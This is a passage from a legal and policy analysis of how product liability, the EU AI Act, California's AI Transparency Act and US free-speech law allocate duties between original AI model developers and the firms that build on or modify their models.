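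The toymaker is the easiest party to hold liable everywhere, because it knew the owl was for small children and could have tested the toy by asking it about matches. Its defence is better in Florida, where a jury can assign some of the fault to the parents and so reduce what the toymaker pays. Under the directive, another person's carelessness doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the child. If the toymaker is based outside the EU, the company that imported the owl is liable as well.

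The developer of the hosted model has a good defence to a product liability claim in Florida. The model isn't defective merely because it gave an answer that would have been fine for an adult. The component-part rule should protect the developer unless its staff helped to design the owl.

That defence doesn't answer a negligence claim. The developer knew that the product was for children, handled every request and could have applied a stricter filter to that account. It might argue that it reasonably left safety to the toymaker, and its terms of service would support this. The parents would reply that adding a filter would have been a small burden and that the developer had no reason to assume a small toymaker would add its own. They would have a fair chance of getting this claim to a jury.

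If the developer had never asked what the account was for, it could say it didn't know about the owl. But the toymaker's instructions to the model would probably mention a young child, and a lawyer would ask why the developer hadn't set up software to look for such instructions.

In Ireland the hosted developer would blame the owl's design, because the toymaker had put a general-purpose model in a toy without a suitable filter. This defence could well succeed, but it would probably fail if the developer had advertised the model as safe for children, since the toymaker would then have used it as intended. If the defence failed and the toymaker couldn't pay, the developer would have to pay the child in full and could only try to recover the toymaker's share afterwards.

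If the owl runs on the open-weight model, the developer may first hear of the owl when the parents sue. In Florida, a negligence claim would have to concern the original release, so the parents would need to argue that no reasonable developer would publish a model that explains matches, which is hardly plausible. In Ireland, the developer would rely on the exemption if it qualified. If it didn't qualify, for example because it sold access to the same model, it could still blame the owl's design.

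In this version, the child would probably have to rely on the toymaker, so her chance of being paid depends on the toymaker's money and insurance. The toymaker avoids the provider's fees but loses a wealthy co-defendant. Under both systems, a developer reduces its risk of liability by giving up control of its model, even when keeping control would have let it protect the child.

The claim against the open-weight developer would be weaker still if the toymaker had fine-tuned the model to sound more cheerful and accidentally made it less cautious. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that firms that modify a model may not know enough about it to find the risks they have created, while the original developer can't predict every modification. They consider clarifying how liability law applies to these firms, but warn that this may not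 be enough alone. They expect lawmakers will also have to require original developers to reduce the risks of modification.

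## Duties that statutes place on developers and builders

A statute can require precautions before anyone is hurt, whereas a claim for compensation comes afterwards. A public authority can also enforce a statute without having a contract with anyone. The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the companies that make models and those that build on them. A narrower California law requires developers to put a particular condition in their licences and to enforce it.

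The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose model, such as Kimi K3, can do many different tasks. A system is something people can use, such as a chatbot that contains the model. The "provider" of either is roughly whoever puts it on the EU market under its own name, so a system and the model inside it can have different providers. A model's provider is normally its original developer, even if people download it from a host such as Hugging Face.

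The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, postponing the rules for high-risk systems and banning some systems that make sexual deepfakes. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Information for firms that build on a general-purpose model | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
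| Ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

### What original developers must tell builders

Article 53 of the Act requires a model's provider to give builders enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. The 2026 amendments did not change this rule, as the current text in the European Commission's *Article 53* shows. The minimum list in the European Union's *Annex 12* includes the tasks the model is meant for, the types of system it can go into and any acceptable use policies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds technical instructions and details of where the training data came from. Providers must offer all this without waiting for builders to ask, though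 they may protect trade secrets. They must also keep fuller records for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

If these documents state that a model isn't suitable for young children, a toymaker can hardly claim not to have known. But Article 53 doesn't require builders to tell the developer what they are making. A developer that asks new customers only for an email address and a credit card number could comply fully and still not know that its model is inside a toy.

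The European Commission explains how it interprets these duties in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. A builder can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers outside the EU have the same duties once a product containing their model goes on sale there. The European Commission (2025) makes an exception for a developer that has clearly excluded the EU market. In that case, it treats the builder as the provider of both the model and the product. Tencent's exclusion for HunyuanImage 3.0 probably meets this test. If the New York start-up ignored the exclusion and sold an image editor in Paris, it would have to document a model it hadn't trained. Meta's exclusion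 for the multimodal Llama 4 models is less likely to work, because Meta lets people in the EU use products that others have built on these models.

### When a builder becomes the provider of a high-risk system

The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include many used for recruitment, policing and asylum decisions. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of someone else's high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or modifies it substantially. It also becomes the provider if it gives someone else's ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

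Suppose a software company sells a writing assistant, and a recruitment agency adapts it to rank job applicants. The agency, not the software company, becomes the provider of the adapted version, which is a high-risk system. The software company must still help the agency comply. Since the 2026 amendments, this help expressly includes, where relevant, technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

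The software company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. Read literally, this exception cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the company from being the provider. Lawmakers can hardly have intended that, since a company would then be worse off for prohibiting the risky use. The exception probably removes only the duty to cooperate and hand over documents, which it specifically mentions.

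A use restriction can therefore matter even if no court would enforce it as a contract. An agency that ignores the ban takes on all of a provider's duties but has no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them, so it may be unable to sell the system lawfully. But the company gets this protection by writing one sentence, and Article 25 doesn't require it to check whether customers obey. It could keep taking money from recruitment agencies while refusing to help them.

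A different part of Article 25 requires a developer that supplies only a model and the provider of the high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The Digital Omnibus added models to this rule by name and introduced fines for breaking it. The rule has no exception for developers that rule out high-risk uses, although a developer could presumably refuse to make an agreement, and the provider would then have to find another model.

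The written agreement is straightforward for a hosted model, because its developer often already has a contract with each customer. It is awkward for an open-weight model, because the Act exempts other free and open-source components from this requirement but not general-purpose models. If the recruitment agency used a downloaded Qwen model, it would need an agreement with Alibaba, which may never have heard of the agency. Perhaps standard terms in the licence would be enough. The Brussels think tank CERRE points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real supply chains are often more complex than the Act's fixed roles. In June 2026 the AI Office was still developing guidelines on these responsibilities, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

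The talking owl would be high-risk only if its AI counted as a safety component and the toy needed an outside safety assessment. The toymaker could argue that conversation has nothing to do with safety. The burned child's parents could reply that, under the amended Act, AI is also a safety component if its failure would endanger health. If they were right, the toymaker would be the provider of the high-risk system, because it sells the owl under its own name.

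### How much retraining makes a new model

A builder that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission thinks this should happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that the most advanced models pose). Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

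Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^24 operations to train. OpenAI's 2.1 million chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b would come to about that much if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The threshold for becoming a model provider is a third of this, or 10^24 operations. A firm that fine-tunes the model with 2 × 10^22 operations, or about 14,000 chip-hours, uses 2% of the threshold amount, so it doesn't become a model provider. It may still have duties as the provider of its finished product.

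A builder that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute has to use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model. In the example, the threshold would fall from 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22. The same fine-tuning would still be below it, but a job of 5 × 10^22 operations would make the firm a provider, even though that job would be far below the 10^24 threshold that would apply if the original developer had disclosed its figure.

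The Commission prefers a ratio because training computation grows with both model size and the amount of data. Fine-tuning a large model on 1,000 documents takes more computation than fine-tuning a small one on the same documents, so a fixed threshold would be stricter for people who modify large models.

Cursor's Composer 2 probably exceeds the limit. Cursor says that only about a quarter of the computation behind the model came from Kimi K2.5. That means Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot had, or nine times the limit, if it counts computation as the Commission does. If Cursor offered Composer 2 in the EU, it would be the provider of a new model and would have to document only its own changes and training data. If Kimi K2.5 has systemic risk, the Commission would presume that Composer 2 does too, and Cursor would have to assess and reduce that risk.

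The Commission acknowledges that few builders do this much training. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model through an API may not count as its modifiers, because the original developer still controls the weights.

Computation is also a poor measure of danger. Williams and colleagues cite research on cheaply removing the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models. Someone who does this to a more capable model could make it much more dangerous while staying far below the one-third threshold. A regulator might still call that person a provider, since the guidelines aren't binding and the underlying test includes changes in systemic risk. But the European Commission has told modifiers that they become providers only in exceptional cases, when they exceed the threshold, so a regulator could hardly blame them for relying on its guidance.

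### Which licences qualify for the open-source exemption

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the documentation for builders or the authorities. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't need a representative there either. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. These exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, but its developer can contest that.

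To qualify, the developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and distribute the model without paying, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The developer can still sell optional services, such as technical support. It doesn't have to disclose the training data in the detail that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires, so a model can qualify without meeting that definition.

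The European Commission's position on use restrictions is less clear. It first states that a licence should restrict use only to ensure attribution and sharing on similar terms, but then allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" for uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and based on objective criteria that don't unfairly target particular users.

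Some of the bans in Stable Diffusion's licence would probably pass this test. The licence bans exploiting children, which is plainly dangerous, and use in asylum cases, where a mistake can violate someone's basic rights. But its bans on medical advice and disparagement are much broader. If one excessive ban is enough to disqualify a licence, most RAILs are at risk. A developer who wants both the restrictions and the exemption should choose a few narrow clauses.

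The table considers only the licence, so a model in the first two rows could still fail on other grounds.

| Model | Relevant term | Does the licence qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Hy3 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | Large products must display the model's name | Probably, because licences may require attribution |
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Eleven forbidden uses | Doubtful |
| Kimi K3 | Large sellers of model access need a separate agreement | Probably not |
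| Llama 4 | Companies with over 700 million users need permission | No |
| FLUX.2 dev | Non-commercial use only | No |

The exemption has an unfortunate effect when a model has a permissive licence and a separate acceptable use policy. A developer's documentation for builders normally has to include the policy, but if Alibaba releases a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 and the model has no systemic risk, Alibaba doesn't have to write that documentation. Builders then have no right to be told about the policy, and Chae and colleagues found that the download doesn't mention it either.

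These guidelines apply only to the AI Act. A developer could qualify for this exemption and still face a compensation claim under the EU's product liability rules, which have their own test for free software.

### The EU ban on sexual deepfake systems

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned companies from supplying systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers any system intended for this, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent them.

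The first Stable Diffusion's adjustable filter would probably not satisfy this rule, because changing a setting is hardly a significant technical modification. Filtering the training data would give a provider a much better defence, and the European Union lists it among possible precautions. The Union also accepts that what a provider can reasonably do about later misuse depends on how the provider released the system.

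The ban applies to systems, so a developer that publishes only weights might argue that it hasn't supplied one. A builder that puts those weights in a photo app couldn't make that argument.

### California's duty to revoke licences

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) is meant to make AI-generated pictures, video and audio traceable. Developers must, as far as feasible, embed hidden information in this content that identifies the developer, the system and the time of creation. A developer that licenses its system to another firm must require that firm by contract to keep the system able to add this information. If the developer learns that the firm has modified the system so that it no longer can, the developer must revoke the licence, and the firm must then stop using the system.

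The Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after a postponement from 1 January. The title of the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* gives the wrong date. The Act originally gave developers 96 hours from discovering the change to revoke the licence. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reported in August that a pending bill, SB 1000, would shorten this to 72 hours. California enacted SB 1000 on 30 September with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The deadline is probably now 72 hours, unless legislators changed that provision before passing the bill. SB 1000 also removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so small developers must now comply.

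If a developer discovers at noon on a Monday that a photo app has stripped out the hidden information, it has until noon on Friday under the original deadline, or noon on Thursday under the shorter one. The penalty in the original Act is $5,000 for each day of violation, so a 30-day delay would cost $150,000, a serious sum for a small firm but not for Google. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can bring the case, so enforcement doesn't depend on the developer having a commercial reason to sue. They can also ask a court to stop a firm that keeps using the system after losing its licence.

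The duty to revoke works best for hosted models, because the developer can close the account. It is a poor fit for open-weight image generators. Stable Diffusion's licence and Apache 2.0 both grant copyright permission irrevocably, and neither requires anyone to keep a labelling feature. A developer would need new terms that limit how people may modify the model, and could lose the EU's open-source exemption by adding them. Someone who received a relabelled copy from a third party might not be a licensee at all.

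Developers have to revoke a licence only if they know about the change. This spares them from monitoring thousands of strangers, but it also gives them a reason not to check for changes. A 2025 amendment partly addresses this. From 1 January 2027, model hosts may not knowingly offer downloads of systems that don't add the required information.

### Regulating builders or original developers

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with firms and individuals who modify models. Lawmakers could regulate the modifiers directly, make original developers reduce the risks of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law.

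Direct regulation could require modifiers to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. The argument for it is that modifiers can undo the original developer's precautions. If a developer trains a model to refuse questions about chemical weapons and someone else removes the refusals, a rule that covers only the developer has little effect. A regulator with power over modifiers could act against the person who created the danger.

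The main objection to rules for modifiers is that there are too many modifiers, from hobbyists to large corporations. A regulator that spent one hour on each of the 170,000 or more Qwen variants would need about 100 people working full-time for a year. Small firms would also struggle with the paperwork and with testing a model they know little about. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest limiting any such rules to modifiers likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

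Original developers are fewer than the people who modify their models, and they generally have more money and expertise. A law could make them add safeguards and limit some modifications. But if their safeguards failed, the regulator might have no power to act against the modifier. Developers might also protect themselves by forbidding harmless modifications. A hospital that wanted to fine-tune a model on its own records could then lose a useful tool because someone else might misuse the model.

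Voluntary guidance and clearer liability rules would burden fewer people. Williams and colleagues recommend that governments combine guidance with rules for original developers, monitor those who modify models, and prepare to regulate some of them directly.

This is sensible for hosted models, because the original developer can inspect a fine-tuning job and refuse it. It is less convincing for open-weight models, whose developers can act only before release. For those models, direct rules should come sooner, at least for companies like Cursor that are easy to find and do a lot of training. Finding an anonymous hobbyist who retrains an image generator to undress people is a job for the police and model hosts, and a duty to file test reports would add little.

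### The free-speech objection to licensing weights

Some proposals go further and would let a government decide whether a developer may publish a model's weights. In the United States, opponents can object that this violates the First Amendment. Courts there are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission to speak.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a government licence to publish his encryption program. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled in 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules and the court never issued a new decision. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

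Opponents of licensing can argue that weights deserve the same protection, because researchers publish them to share results and others study them to learn how a model works. A permit system could also let officials suppress a model because they dislike its answers about politics.

However, model weights are less like speech than source code is. Programmers read code to follow one another's reasoning, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, and no person wrote them. A government could also argue that it objects to what the file does rather than to any idea it expresses. The Second Circuit accepted a similar argument in 2001, when it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

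A court might therefore accept a narrow permit rule for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, but reject one that covered all image generators. Buytaert's proposal to block a release only on clear evidence of catastrophic harm would be easier to defend than a general requirement for official approval. The mandatory safety tests that Amodei wants would raise the same problem if officials could use the results to stop publication.

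California's law doesn't require permission to publish a model, but developers could object that it forces them to attach a message to other people's pictures. That objection is weaker because the message is factual and hidden. Free expression is also a right in the EU, and the Digital Omnibus presents the deepfake ban as a justified limit on it. The ban covers only child sexual abuse material and realistic images of identifiable people, and it requires only reasonable safeguards from the makers of general-purpose systems.
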